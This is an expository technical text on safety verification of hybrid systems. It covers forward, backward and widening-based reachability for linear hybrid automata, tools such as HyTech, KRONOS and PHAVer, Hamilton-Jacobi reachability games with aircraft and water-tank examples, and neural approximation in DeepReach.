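For a set $P$ of states, let $P^{\nearrow}$ be the states that the system can reach from $P$ by letting time pass without a jump, including $P$ itself. Let $\mathrm{post}(P)$ be the states it can reach from $P$ by exactly one jump. The forward procedure starts from the initial set $I$ and computes

$$R_0 = I^{\nearrow}, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \mathrm{post}(R_i)^{\nearrow}.$$

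If a round adds nothing, the procedure has found every reachable state and can stop. Proposition 4.1 of the 1995 paper describes the result as the *least fixpoint*, or smallest solution, of the equation $X = (I \cup \mathrm{post}(X))^{\nearrow}$. Larger sets may also satisfy the equation, such as the reachable set together with a cycle of states that no run from $I$ enters.

For the gas burner, the first leak gives $x = y = z$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. A jump to "sealed" resets $x$ to 0. As time then passes, $y = x + z$ and $z$ stays between 0 and 1. The next leak can begin once $x$ reaches 30, and the computation continues in the same way.

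| Leak | While leaking, with $0 \le x \le 1$ | While sealed afterwards, with $x \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | $x = y = z$ | $0 \le z \le 1$, $\ y = x + z$ |
| Second | $0 \le z - x \le 1$, $\ y \ge 30 + z$ | $0 \le z \le 2$, $\ y \ge 30 + x + z$ |
| Third | $0 \le z - x \le 2$, $\ y \ge 60 + z$ | $0 \le z \le 3$, $\ y \ge 60 + x + z$ |

Each further leak adds states with more leakage than any before, so the loop never stops. A person can see the pattern and prove by induction that, after $n$ earlier leaks, the states while leaking satisfy $0 \le z - x \le n$ and $y \ge 30n + z$. The leakage $z$ is then at most $n + 1$. If $20z > y$, then $19z > 30n$ and therefore $19(n+1) > 30n$, which is possible only for $n = 0$ or $n = 1$. In those cases the leakage is at most 2 seconds, so $y$ is below 40. The same argument works for the sealed location, so the burner meets the requirement, and would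 still meet it if the 60 seconds were reduced to 40.

Alur and colleagues finish the induction differently. They merge the infinite list of sets for the leaking location, apart from the first leak, into the single inequality $31z \le y + 30x$ and present the result as exact. It is slightly too large, because it includes states where a leak begins at 20 seconds with half a second of leakage so far, although no second leak can begin before 30 seconds. The extra states don't affect the conclusion, since the larger set also satisfies the requirement.

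Each round of the loop is exact. If an unsafe state is reachable, some run leads to it in finitely many jumps, so the loop will find it. If the system is safe, the loop may never terminate. Alur and colleagues (1993) therefore called such methods *semidecision procedures*, which give correct answers if they terminate. Because reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, no exact procedure can terminate on all of them.

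### Why the sets remain polyhedra

The loop depends on two lemmas. If a set of states is a finite union of polyhedra, then the states reached from it by letting time pass or taking a jump also form a finite union of polyhedra (Lemma 4.1), and so do the states that lead to it by either step (Lemma 4.2).

Suppose the burner has just entered the sealed location, with $x = 0$, $y = z$ and $0 \le z \le 1$. After a further time $t$, the values are

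$$x' = t, \qquad y' = z + t, \qquad z' = z.$$

The states reachable at *some* time are those for which a suitable $t \ge 0$ exists. We eliminate $t$ by substituting $t = x'$, which gives $y' = x' + z'$, $x' \ge 0$ and $0 \le z' \le 1$. In general, each inequality containing $t$ gives a lower or an upper bound on it, and a suitable $t$ exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. These comparisons are again linear inequalities. If the location invariant is convex, we only need to check it at the two ends of a straight trajectory, because it then also holds in between.

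This also works if the rate may vary within fixed bounds. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi's *HyTech* gives the example of a temperature that starts at 2 degrees and rises at between 2 and 4 degrees per minute. After $t$ minutes it lies between $2 + 2t$ and $2 + 4t$, and these inequalities describe a wedge with straight sides. If the rate depended on the temperature, the boundaries would generally be curves, and the lemmas would no longer apply.

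Eliminating $t$ can take a lot of computation, since even ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produce a hundred comparisons. Programs often also store a polyhedron by its corners and its *rays*, the directions in which it extends without limit. Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella, in *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, explain that this helps because a program can let time pass by adding the possible directions of motion as rays and then cutting the result back to the location invariant. The burner's first leak is the point $(0,0,0)$ with the ray $(1,1,1)$, cut off at $x = 1$.

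Cutting a polyhedron is easier with its inequalities than with its corners, so programs keep both descriptions and convert between them. This conversion can take exponential time. A box in 20 dimensions needs only 40 inequalities but has over a million corners. The program can instead treat the box's 20 variables separately and store 20 intervals. Frehse and colleagues describe a similar saving whenever the variables can be split into groups so that no inequality contains variables from more than one group.

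The program must also detect when a round has added no new states. This is hard with unions, because several old polyhedra may together cover a new one even if none contains it alone. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 together cover the interval from 0 to 2. Frehse and colleagues' algorithm compares each new polyhedron with the old ones one at a time, so it may explore some states again, but it doesn't miss any. To save time, it compares their bounding boxes first, since a polyhedron cannot lie inside another if its box extends beyond the other's.

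### Backward from the unsafe states

The backward procedure starts from the set $B$ of states that violate the requirement. Let $P^{\swarrow}$ be the states from which the system can enter $P$ by letting time pass, including $P$ itself, and let $\mathrm{pre}(P)$ be the states from which it can enter $P$ by one jump. Then

$$R_0 = B^{\swarrow}, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \mathrm{pre}(R_i)^{\swarrow}.$$

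If the loop stops, the system is safe exactly when the final set contains no initial state. A state belongs to the predecessor set of $P$ if *some* behaviour leads from it into $P$. The recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes instead requires a control that leads into the set under every disturbance.

We can analyze the gas burner by tracking the balance $b = 20z - y$. The burner violates the requirement if $b > 0$ at 60 seconds or later. By then it must have leaked for more than 3 seconds in total, since $20z > y \ge 60$. The balance rises by 19 per second during a leak and falls by 1 per second between leaks, so a full one-second leak and the shortest possible gap of 30 seconds change $b$ by $19 - 30 = -11$.

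We can now ask which states at the start of a leak could lead to a violation:

| Leaks until the violation, including this one | Leakage so far | Balance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z > 2$ | $b > -19$ |
| 2 | $z > 1$ | $b > -8$ |
| 3 | $z > 0$ | $b > 3$ |
| 4 | no further condition | $b > 14$ |

A burner with four leaks to go needs $b > 14$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ must be positive, so the third row already includes this state. Each further step back raises the required balance by 11 and adds no new states, so the loop stops. The burner starts with $z = 0$ and $b = 0$, which satisfies none of the rows, so it is safe. Alur and colleagues count each jump as a round, and in their calculation the seventh round adds no new states.

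In this example, the backward loop terminates without induction by hand, because states many leaks away from the target are already in the computed set. In general, neither the forward nor the backward loop is guaranteed to terminate, and one may terminate where the other doesn't.

### Forcing the loop to stop

Alur and colleagues also give a procedure that always stops but may return a set larger than the reachable set. It changes the forward loop in two ways. First, it replaces the union of polyhedra in each location with their *convex hull*, the smallest convex polyhedron that contains them all. This leaves one polyhedron per location and makes it easy to check whether a new set lies inside an old one.

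The second change is *widening*, which compares two successive polyhedra and extrapolates. Roughly, it keeps the inequalities of the earlier polyhedron that the later one also satisfies, and drops the rest. For example, suppose a triangle grows from

$$0 \le y \le x \le 4 - y \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0 \le y \le x \le 6 - y.$$

The bound $x \le 4 - y$ no longer holds, so widening drops it, leaving the infinite wedge $0 \le y \le x$. A polyhedron has finitely many inequalities to drop, so the sequence must stop growing. The procedure needs to widen in only one location on each loop of the automaton's graph.

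For the gas burner, Alur and colleagues widen in the leaking location.

1. The first leak gives $x = y = z$ and $0 \le x \le 1$, as before.
2. A second leak can start with $x = 0$, $0 \le z \le 1$ and $y \ge 30 + z$. The convex hull of these states and the initial state $(0,0,0)$ satisfies $y \ge 31z$. After time passes, the set is $0 \le x \le 1$, $0 \le z - x \le 1$ and $31z \le y + 30x$. In the first step $z - x$ was at most 0. This bound has failed, so widening removes the upper limit on $z - x$ altogether. The inequality $31z \le y + 30x$ survives because it held in the first step too, with equality.
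3. Another leak from this larger set leads to no new states, so the procedure stops.

The final sets are

$$\text{leaking: } \ 0 \le x \le 1, \quad x \le z, \quad 31z \le y + 30x,$$
$$\text{sealed: } \ x \ge 0, \quad z \ge 0, \quad x + z \le y, \quad x + 31z \le y + 30.$$

The inequality $31z \le y + 30$ holds in both locations. It implies $20z \le y$ once $y$ reaches $600/11$, or about 54.5 seconds, which proves the requirement. The calculation took 0.2 seconds on a Sun workstation and automatically derived the inequality that Alur and colleagues had obtained by induction.

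Taking the convex hull loses some precision, though, because it fills in states between the separate leaks. The burner leaks for at most one twentieth of any period of 45 seconds or more, but the final sets are too large to prove this. They contain a state with 2.4 seconds of leakage after 45 seconds, which is more than a twentieth. The true maximum at that time is 2 seconds, because a third leak cannot begin until at least 60 seconds have passed. Widening can lose more precision. If the triangle above stopped growing at $x \le 6 - y$, the wedge would still contain points with $x = 100$, so a check against an unsafe region at $x \ge 50$ would be inconclusive.

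The same procedure found the four conditions for the water-level monitor in 0.4 seconds. In Fischer's protocol, where a process may take up to $a$ time units to write and must wait at least $b$ before it checks, Alur and colleagues left $a$ and $b$ as unknown constants. The analysis found in 0.3 seconds that two processes can use the resource at the same time only if $a \ge b$, or only if $11a \ge 10b$ when the second process's clock runs 10 percent fast. The procedure can find such conditions because it treats an unknown constant as a variable with rate 0.

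Convex hulls and widening came from the analysis of computer programs. In *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, Cousot and Halbwachs (1978) used them to find linear relations that hold among a program's variables whenever the program reaches a given line. In *Delay analysis in synchronous programs*, Halbwachs described the method as old but little applied, and used it on programs that count delays. He also co-wrote the 1995 paper, which cites both works.

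### Splitting states into groups

Partition refinement looks for a finite bisimulation, which o-minimal systems always have but other systems may not. It starts with coarse groups of states and splits any group in which some states can move into another group and others cannot. A group that needs no such split is *stable*.

For the water-level monitor, the procedure first separates levels from 1 to 12 inches from all other levels in each location. In location 1, where the pump has at most 2 seconds left to run, the group of permitted levels isn't stable. Just after the "off" signal goes out, water at 9 inches will rise to 11, but water at 11 inches will rise to 13, above the 12-inch limit. The pump has $2 - x$ seconds left, so the water will stop rising at $y + 2 - x$, and the procedure has to separate the states with $y - x \le 10$ from the others. The monitor enters location 1 at $x = 0$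 and $y = 10$, which is just inside the safe group.

Location 3 must be split similarly. The water level there falls by 2 inches per second until the pump starts, so it ends at $y + 2x - 4$. It stays at or above 1 inch only if $y + 2x \ge 5$. The monitor enters with $x = 0$ and $y = 5$, which again just meets the condition. Once the remaining groups are stable, none that the monitor can enter contains a level below 1 or above 12.

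Alur and colleagues use a version that combines splitting with a forward search and comes from earlier work on finite-state systems. It examines only groups it has found reachable from the initial states, so it needn't split a group the system never enters. It stops if the coarsest stable division has finitely many groups. Otherwise, the splitting can continue forever.

### Requirements with deadlines

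Some requirements say more than that the system must avoid certain states. The 1995 paper writes them in a language called *timed computation tree logic* (TCTL). For a condition $p$, three typical formulas are:

- $\exists\Diamond\, p$: some run reaches a state where $p$ holds;
- $\forall\Box\, p$: $p$ holds at every moment of every run;
- $\forall\Diamond_{\le c}\, p$: every run reaches a state where $p$ holds within $c$ time units.

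The third formula applies only to runs in which time grows without limit, since a run in which time stops would otherwise violate any later deadline. For the same reason, the model-checking procedure assumes that the system is nonzeno.

The procedure finds all states that satisfy a formula. For $\exists\Diamond\, p$, it works backward from the states where $p$ holds. For $\forall\Box\, p$, it works backward from the states where $p$ fails and then takes the complement. A deadline requires an extra clock $c_0$ that starts at 0. To check that the pump starts within 6 seconds, the procedure first collects all states with $c_0 > 6$. It then repeatedly adds states from which the system can enter the collection while the pump remains off. A state satisfies the deadline if it is outside the final collection when $c_0 = 0$. In the monitor's normal cycle, the pump is off for at most 3.5 + 2 = 5.5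 seconds, so the cycle meets the deadline.

Alur and colleagues base these steps on a single operation. Given two sets of states, it finds the states from which the system can enter the first set within one period of waiting and one jump, without leaving the second set on the way. Lemma 4.3 shows that this operation also turns unions of polyhedra into unions of polyhedra. The computation always stops for the multirate timed systems of Theorem 3.1, but may not for other linear hybrid automata.

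### The reactor and its two rods

One example is checking whether a nuclear reactor will ever need an emergency shutdown. The coolant starts at 3 degrees and heats up by 6 degrees per second. When it reaches 15 degrees, the controller must insert one of two control rods. The first cools it by 4 degrees per second and the second by 3, and the controller removes the rod when the coolant is back at 3 degrees. A rod then needs a recovery time $T$ before it can be used again. If neither rod is ready when the coolant reaches 15 degrees, the reactor has to shut down.

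Heating up takes $12/6 = 2$ seconds. Cooling takes $12/4 = 3$ seconds with the first rod and $12/3 = 4$ with the second. If $T$ is longer than 2 seconds, the rods have to alternate. The first rod then rests while the coolant heats up, the second rod cools it, and it heats up again, which takes 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 seconds. The second rod rests for only 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. In general, with a heating time $\tau_r$ and cooling times $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the reactor never needs to shut down exactly when

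$$2\tau_r + \tau_1 \ge T \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\tau_r + \tau_2 \ge T.$$

For these speeds the longest safe recovery time is 7 seconds, so $T = 6$ is safe and $T = 8$ isn't.

KRONOS, a model checker developed in Grenoble, confirms both cases by working backward from the shutdown. Let $\theta$ be the temperature, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the times since the last use of each rod. With no rod inserted, the coolant will reach 15 degrees in $(15 - \theta)/6$ seconds. For $T = 6$, the first rod won't be ready by then if

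$$x_1 + \frac{15 - \theta}{6} < 6, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 6x_1 < \theta + 21.$$

The first round therefore adds the states in which this inequality holds for both rods. The second and third rounds add states that lead to these, and the fourth adds nothing. The final set contains no state in which both rods have rested for at least 6 seconds, so a reactor that starts in such a state is safe.

For $T = 8$, the set keeps growing until it contains every permitted state. The reactor may complete a few cycles before the controller needs a rod that has not rested long enough. If the reactor starts at 3 degrees with both rods ready and uses the first rod first, the controller needs the second rod for the second time after 18 seconds, when that rod has rested for only 7 seconds. If it uses the second rod first, the same problem occurs after 13 seconds.

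KRONOS took less than a tenth of a second for each of the four sets of parameters in the paper. It took longer to determine whether a billiard ball bouncing around a frictionless table would ever hit another ball. This took 10 rounds and about half a second on a table of 3 by 8 units, but 55 rounds and 7 to 8 seconds on one of 13 by 10, although the automaton has the same four locations in both cases, one for each combination of directions.

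### HyTech, and what its authors thought it was good for

HyTech was the main early tool for linear hybrid automata. *A User Guide to HyTech*, by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, describes three generations of it. The first was written in Mathematica, a system for symbolic calculation, and represented sets of states as formulas. The second used Halbwachs's library of polyhedron operations for part of the work and was about ten times faster. The third dropped Mathematica and was a further hundred to a thousand times faster. Because of a restriction in the library, it accepted only non-strict inequalities. A user would have to write the water-level monitor's unsafe region $y > 12$ as $y \ge 12$, and the water does reach 12.

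HyTech can also compute which values of a design parameter make a system safe. It treats the parameter as a variable that never changes, computes the reachable unsafe states, and eliminates all the other variables. The resulting condition describes the unsafe values of the parameter. In one example from Henzinger and colleagues, a gate at a railway crossing has to close before a train comes within 10 metres. The train travels at up to 50 metres per time unit after it passes a sensor. The gate closes when the controller's clock has counted 5 time units, but the clock may run up to 10 percent slow or fast. HyTech computes that the sensor must be more than $287\tfrac{7}{9}$ metres from the crossing.

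We can check this by hand. A clock that runs at rate 0.9 takes $5/0.9$ time units to count to 5. In that time the train covers up to $277\tfrac{7}{9}$ metres, and adding the 10 metres gives $287\tfrac{7}{9}$. In larger systems, the worst combination of delays may be much less obvious.

When a system is unsafe, HyTech prints a run that leads to an unsafe state. This is useful for debugging, but the run may be possible only in a simplified model. Henzinger and colleagues replaced the curved temperature law of a thermostat with fixed ranges of rates so that HyTech could analyse it. HyTech then found a run in which the heater is on for two thirds of the first 2 minutes, with the room warming as slowly and cooling as fast as the simplified model allows. The original thermostat runs its heater for only about 0.9 minutes of that time, so the run is a false alarm. A proof of safety does carry over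 to the original thermostat, because the simplified model includes all of the original's runs. HyTech proved in 73 rounds that the heater is on for less than two thirds of the first hour.

The user had to limit that analysis to 60 minutes to make sure it would stop. Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech stopped by itself on most of the examples they tried. They consider the theoretical question of termination less important than it may seem, because a user whose computer has run out of memory gains little from knowing that the computation would eventually have finished. This is fair for everyday use, but a user can learn from decidability results whether more time or memory could help at all.

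They recommend KRONOS, UPPAAL or another tool for timed automata when a system is mostly discrete and its only continuous variables are clocks, because algorithms designed for clocks are faster and always stop on timed automata. They recommend numerical tools for systems whose difficulty lies mainly in their continuous motion, because constant bounds on the rates are likely to be too crude. HyTech was most successful on systems in which discrete and continuous behaviour interact closely. Its users applied it to an audio protocol, an aircraft's landing gear and a steam boiler, among others. The *HyTech* page in CPS-VO's online directory of verification tools now lists it as inactive.

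According to *PHAVer*, which presents a later tool of the same name, HyTech's limitations restricted it to relatively simple systems. HyTech's numbers could become too large for the computer to store, whereas PHAVer calculates exactly with numbers of any size. To force a computation to stop, PHAVer can limit the number of inequalities in a polyhedron and the number of digits in their coefficients. Only finitely many polyhedra fit within such limits, so a growing sequence of them must eventually stop. PHAVer always rounds outward, so the result contains the true set but is again an over-approximation. *Revisiting Polyhedral Analysis* describes the same two problems that the 1995 paper faced: operations on polyhedra can require a great deal of computation, and convex approximations lose accuracy.

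Frehse and colleagues report that better algorithms have made the analysis of linear hybrid automata several orders of magnitude faster since HyTech. Some of the gain comes from faster operations on polyhedra, and some from doing fewer of them. One method starts with a very coarse over-approximation and looks for a run to an unsafe state. It then checks whether the automaton permits that run by testing whether a finite list of linear inequalities has a solution. If the run is impossible, the method refines the approximation just enough to exclude it and tries again, so it computes detailed sets only where the coarse ones produce a false alarm.

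## Games in continuous time and with switching modes

The procedures for hybrid automata find every state that a run can reach, but they don't include a controller that tries to prevent bad runs. Bertsekas and Rhodes's recursion includes one, but it works in discrete time and has no switching modes. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) combined the two approaches in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* to design safe controllers for aircraft and automated cars. Their method solves one game in continuous time within each location and another over the jumps between locations.

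### A function whose sign marks the unsafe states

Because continuous time has no next step to work backward from, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* describes a set of states by a function. Let $l(x)$ be negative inside the unsafe set, zero on its boundary and positive outside, such as the signed distance to the boundary. For a state $x$ with time $\tau$ left, let $V(x,\tau)$ be the lowest value that $l$ takes along the trajectory when the controller tries to maximize this lowest value and the disturbance tries to minimize it. The disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set within time $\tau$ exactly when $V(x,\tau) \le 0$.

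Bansal, in *Introduction to Reachability*, a set of slides, derives the equation for $V$ by dynamic programming. Suppose for the moment that only the value of $l$ at the end counts. If the system moves according to $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, then over a short time $\delta$

$$V(x,\tau+\delta) \approx \max_u \min_d V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,d),\, \tau\big) \approx V(x,\tau) + \delta \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

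Subtracting $V(x,\tau)$ and dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} = H, \qquad H = \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d), \qquad V(x,0) = l(x).$$

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*, and $H$ is its *Hamiltonian*. Rufus Isaacs worked on such games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, with dogfights and missile evasion in mind.

Take $\dot x = u + d$ with $|u| \le 1$ and $|d| \le 1.5$, and let the unsafe set be $|x| \le 1$, so $l(x) = |x| - 1$. To the right of the unsafe set, the controller pushes right at speed 1 and the disturbance pushes left at 1.5. This gives $H = -0.5$, and the same holds on the left. Therefore

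$$V(x,\tau) = |x| - 1 - 0.5\tau$$

near the boundary, and the controller cannot avoid a collision from any state with $|x| \le 1 + 0.5\tau$. From $x = 3$, it can hold out for just under 4 time units.

### Remembering an earlier collision

The equation so far has a flaw that appears when the disturbance is weaker, say $|d| \le 0.5$. The controller can then push the state away from zero at a net speed of 0.5, so $H = 0.5$ and $V = |x| - 1 + 0.5\tau$. The computed unsafe set shrinks as $\tau$ grows and is empty once $\tau > 2$. Even a state that starts inside the original unsafe set then counts as safe, because it can leave before the end.

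Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, prove that a small change fixes this:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} = \min\{0,\, H\}.$$

Now $V$ cannot rise as $\tau$ grows. For $|d| \le 0.5$, the unsafe set stays at $|x| \le 1$. For $|d| \le 1.5$, the result is the same as before, because $H$ was already negative.

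The proof gives the disturbance an extra input $s$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. By setting $s = 0$, the disturbance can freeze the system inside the unsafe set, so a trajectory that enters the set can also end there. The extra input gives the disturbance no other advantage, because a slowed trajectory visits only states that the original trajectory also visits. The minimum of $sH$ over $s$ between 0 and 1 is $\min(H, 0)$, which is the new right-hand side.

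Tomlin and colleagues had already used the minimum with zero in 2000, but only at states where $V \le 0$. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this can make the solution discontinuous and hard to compute. Another early version took the minimum after solving the equation, but this proved unsound for some non-convex problems.

The same minimum appears in the discrete game. Let $J_n(q)$ be 1 if the controller can keep a finite system safe for $n$ steps from state $q$, and 0 otherwise. Tomlin and colleagues write the recursion as

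$$J_{n+1}(q) - J_n(q) = \min\Big\{0,\ \max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2} J_n(q') - J_n(q)\Big\},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the controller's move, $\sigma_2$ the environment's, and $q'$ the worst state to which these moves can lead. The minimum with zero does the job of the intersection in Bertsekas's recursion, since a state that is already lost stays lost.

The function $V$ can have corners, where it has no gradient, and several functions may satisfy the continuous equation everywhere else. In the example with $|d| \le 1.5$, the formula $|x| - 1 - 0.5\tau$ satisfies the equation everywhere except at $x = 0$, where its value falls below −1. The true $V$ stops falling at −1 because $l$ is never below −1. Mathematicians single out the right solution, called the *viscosity solution*, by adding a small smoothing term to the equation and letting that term shrink to zero.

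### What each player knows

In the discrete game, the Controller commits to an input and Nature replies. In the continuous game, the disturbance can use *non-anticipative strategies*, meaning its input at any moment may depend on the control up to and including that moment, but not on later control. Real disturbances and opponents may know less. Mitchell and colleagues accept this difference because it can only make the computed unsafe set larger than it would be if the players reacted to the state alone.

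The order in which the two inputs are chosen matters when they interact. Suppose $\dot x = u\,d$, where the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$ are each either −1 or 1. Whoever chooses second, knowing the first choice, decides which way the system moves. If the disturbance is chosen second, the unsafe set grows by 1 per time unit in each direction. If the control is chosen second, the set doesn't grow.

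The course notes *HJ reachability* define the unavoidable set by "there is a disturbance signal such that, for all control signals, the system enters", which can mislead. Read literally, this definition makes the disturbance fix its whole signal in advance, and the controller could then always escape in the example just given. The equation in the same notes instead lets the disturbance respond to the control.

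Changing the maxima and minima gives the other reachability questions. The last column shows how fast the set $|x| \le 1$ grows on each side for $\dot x = u + d$ with $|u| \le 1$ and $|d| \le 1.5$.

| Question | Hamiltonian | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Can some behaviour enter the set? | $\min_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$ | 2.5 |
| Can the disturbance force entry against every controller? | $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$ | 0.5 |
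| Can the controller force entry against every disturbance? | $\min_u \max_d \nabla V \cdot f$ | 0 |
| Can the disturbance force entry if the controller always uses $u = 0$? | $\min_d \nabla V \cdot f$ | 1.5 |

The first row is the 1995 question, and the last is the one that matters for a neural network that already controls a system.

Worst-case analysis also lets a disturbance change arbitrarily fast, which is too pessimistic for an unknown quantity that is constant or changes slowly. In *Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation for Reach–Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2011) show the effect on an underwater vehicle in a current of unknown direction. If the direction can jump at any moment, the vehicle is guaranteed to reach its goal from only a few starting points. Treating the direction as a fourth state variable and limiting how fast it turns enlarges this set of starting points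 but adds a dimension to the computation.

### Two aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on the two-car pursuit game, which they also use as a model of two aircraft at the same altitude. Only the relative position matters, so three variables are enough. With the first aircraft at the origin and facing along the $x$ axis, the other is at $(x,y)$ with relative heading $\psi$, and

$$\dot x = -v_1 + v_2\cos\psi + \omega_1 y, \qquad \dot y = v_2 \sin\psi - \omega_1 x, \qquad \dot\psi = \omega_2 - \omega_1.$$

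The speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ are constant, and the players choose the turn rates $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. The turn rates enter linearly and separately, so each player's best choice is to turn as hard as possible in the direction given by the sign of a known expression in $\nabla V$.

For identical vehicles this game has an exact solution. Mitchell and colleagues compared their result with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The average error was less than 3 percent of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. The error can have either sign, so the program doesn't guarantee an over-approximation. The theorem applies only to the exact solution of the equation. Methods from viability theory can guarantee an over-approximation, but they locate the boundary only to within a grid cell.

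They then applied precomputed sets to about 1,600 cases of recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada, with a required separation of five nautical miles. For each pair of aircraft they solved two games, one with each aircraft as the pursuer, and raised an alarm if either aircraft was inside the other's unsafe set. The method caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms, which is very few for an analysis in which one aircraft deliberately chases the other. In one conflict, between a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles and one from Philadelphia to San Francisco, the records show that the air traffic controller ordered the second aircraft to descend. The cases all came from one region, so they cannot show how often the method would miss a conflict elsewhere.

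### Adding jumps

The hybrid automata of Alur and his co-authors don't assign transitions to players, but in a game each transition belongs to either the controller or the environment. The controller decides when *controllable* transitions happen, such as sending a signal to a pump, and the environment decides when *uncontrollable* ones happen, such as the pump's response.

Take the water tank again. The level must stay between 1 and 12 inches, rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 with it off. This time, let the controller send its signals whenever it likes, and let the pump respond at any moment up to 2 seconds later. The problem is to find out when the signals are safe. Start with all levels from 1 to 12 in all four locations and remove the losing states round by round:

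1. With an "off" signal pending for $x$ seconds, the pump may run for another $2 - x$ seconds, so remove the states with $y + 2 - x > 12$. With an "on" signal pending, remove those with $y - 2(2 - x) < 1$.
2. With the pump on and no signal pending, a signal above 10 inches now comes too late, and waiting makes things worse. Remove levels above 10. With the pump off, remove levels below 5 for the same reason.
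3. The pump may also respond at once. With an "off" signal pending, an immediate response below 5 inches leads to a state that the second round removed, so remove levels below 5. With an "on" signal pending, remove levels above 10.
4. Nothing more needs removing. With the pump on at 3 inches, for example, the controller can wait until the level reaches 5.

The controller may therefore send either signal at any level from 5 to 10 inches. It must send the "off" signal before the level rises above 10 inches and the "on" signal before it falls below 5.

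The 1995 backward procedure would mark every state of this tank as unsafe, because the controller might never send another signal. In the game, a state is lost only if the environment has a winning reply to everything the controller can do.

For a general set $W$ of states that still look safe, Tomlin and colleagues use three operations:

- $\mathrm{Pre}_1(W)$ contains the states of $W$ from which the controller can force a jump that stays in $W$, whatever the environment does;
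- $\mathrm{Pre}_2(W^c)$ contains all states outside $W$, plus those inside from which, whatever the controller does, the environment has some jump that leads out of $W$;
- $\mathrm{Reach}(G, E)$ contains the states from which, whatever the control, some disturbance drives the system into $G$ without first touching $E$.

Each round computes

$$W_{i+1} = W_i \setminus \mathrm{Reach}\big(\mathrm{Pre}_2(W_i^c),\ \mathrm{Pre}_1(W_i)\big).$$

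It removes the states from which the environment can force a loss before the controller can jump to safety. If the sets stop changing, the last one is the largest controlled invariant set of the hybrid system.

$\mathrm{Reach}$ is the hard part. Tomlin and colleagues compute it with two coupled equations, one for the set that the disturbance wants to enter and one for the controller's escape set, each of which freezes where the other has already won. The Hamiltonians in this scheme can be discontinuous, so the theory of viscosity solutions doesn't cover it. Margellos and Lygeros offer a sounder basis with a single value function. Suppose a player wants to reach a target, where $l \le 0$, and must stay where $h \le 0$ on the way. A trajectory that arrives at time $s$ then gets the score

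$$\max\Big\{\, l(x(s)),\ \max_{r \le s} h(x(r)) \Big\},$$

which is at most 0 only if the trajectory reaches the target and has violated no constraint before. The player picks the best arrival time and the opponent makes the score as high as it can. Both the value function and its Hamiltonian are continuous, so existing numerical methods apply.

One example in the 2000 paper is a manoeuvre for two aircraft on conflicting courses. Each turns 90 degrees to the right, flies a half circle and returns to its original heading. The computation stopped after three rounds and gives the relative positions at which the aircraft may start the manoeuvre and those at which they must. If they start too early, they come too close to each other during or after the manoeuvre. From some positions no starting time is safe, but a wider half circle makes more positions safe.

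### Where the synthesis fails or doesn't stop

Another example is an autopilot that must keep an airliner's speed and flight-path angle within limits. Near the corner of low speed and steep climb, even full throttle and the lowest pitch cannot keep the aircraft within them. The continuous calculation correctly excluded this corner from the safe region. When Tomlin and colleagues added the autopilot's modes, however, the hybrid procedure classified the entire region as safe. The controller could switch modes infinitely often in zero time, so time in the model stopped advancing before the aircraft left the region. They fixed this by requiring a minimum time in each mode. The tank has the same problem if the pump responds instantly, because a controller could switch it on and off forever at 12 inches without any time passing.

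Whether the procedure stops depends on the class of system, as it does without a controller. Tomlin and colleagues report that synthesis is decidable for timed automata. For linear hybrid automata, each round can be computed because the operations again turn polyhedra into polyhedra, but the procedure may never stop. Henzinger and colleagues studied the corresponding games for rectangular automata.

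Later work automated more of this. In *Reachability Games for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli compute the states from which the controller can force a linear hybrid automaton into a target. Their main step, which they built on PHAVer, finds the states that *must* reach one polyhedron while avoiding another. In *Effective Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Systems*, Asarin, Bournez and colleagues treat modes with linear differential equations and approximate the reachable states to decide when a controller should switch.

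### From grids to neural networks

For general nonlinear motion, programs store $V$ at the points of a grid and update it in small time steps. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively in up to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. Computers have since become much faster. Tomlin and colleagues needed about 75 minutes for some 90,000 points, whereas a 2025 calculation with over a million took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. But each added dimension multiplies the number of points by 100, so a machine 10,000 times faster can handle only two more dimensions in the same time.

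*DeepReach* (2020), by Bansal and Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network. The network takes the state and the remaining time and returns an estimate of $V$, and its size need not grow exponentially with the dimension. A later variant writes the estimate as

$$V_\theta(x,\tau) = l(x) + \tau\, N_\theta(x,\tau),$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network, so the estimate is exact at $\tau = 0$. Training picks random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce the average size of the *residual*,

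$$\rho = \max\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial \tau} - H,\ \ V_\theta - l\Big\},$$

which is zero for the true value function. This is another way to write the equation with the minimum: $V$ may not exceed $l$, and where it is below $l$ it must obey $\partial V/\partial\tau = H$. Training begins with short times and lengthens them gradually. No one has to supply correct values of $V$.

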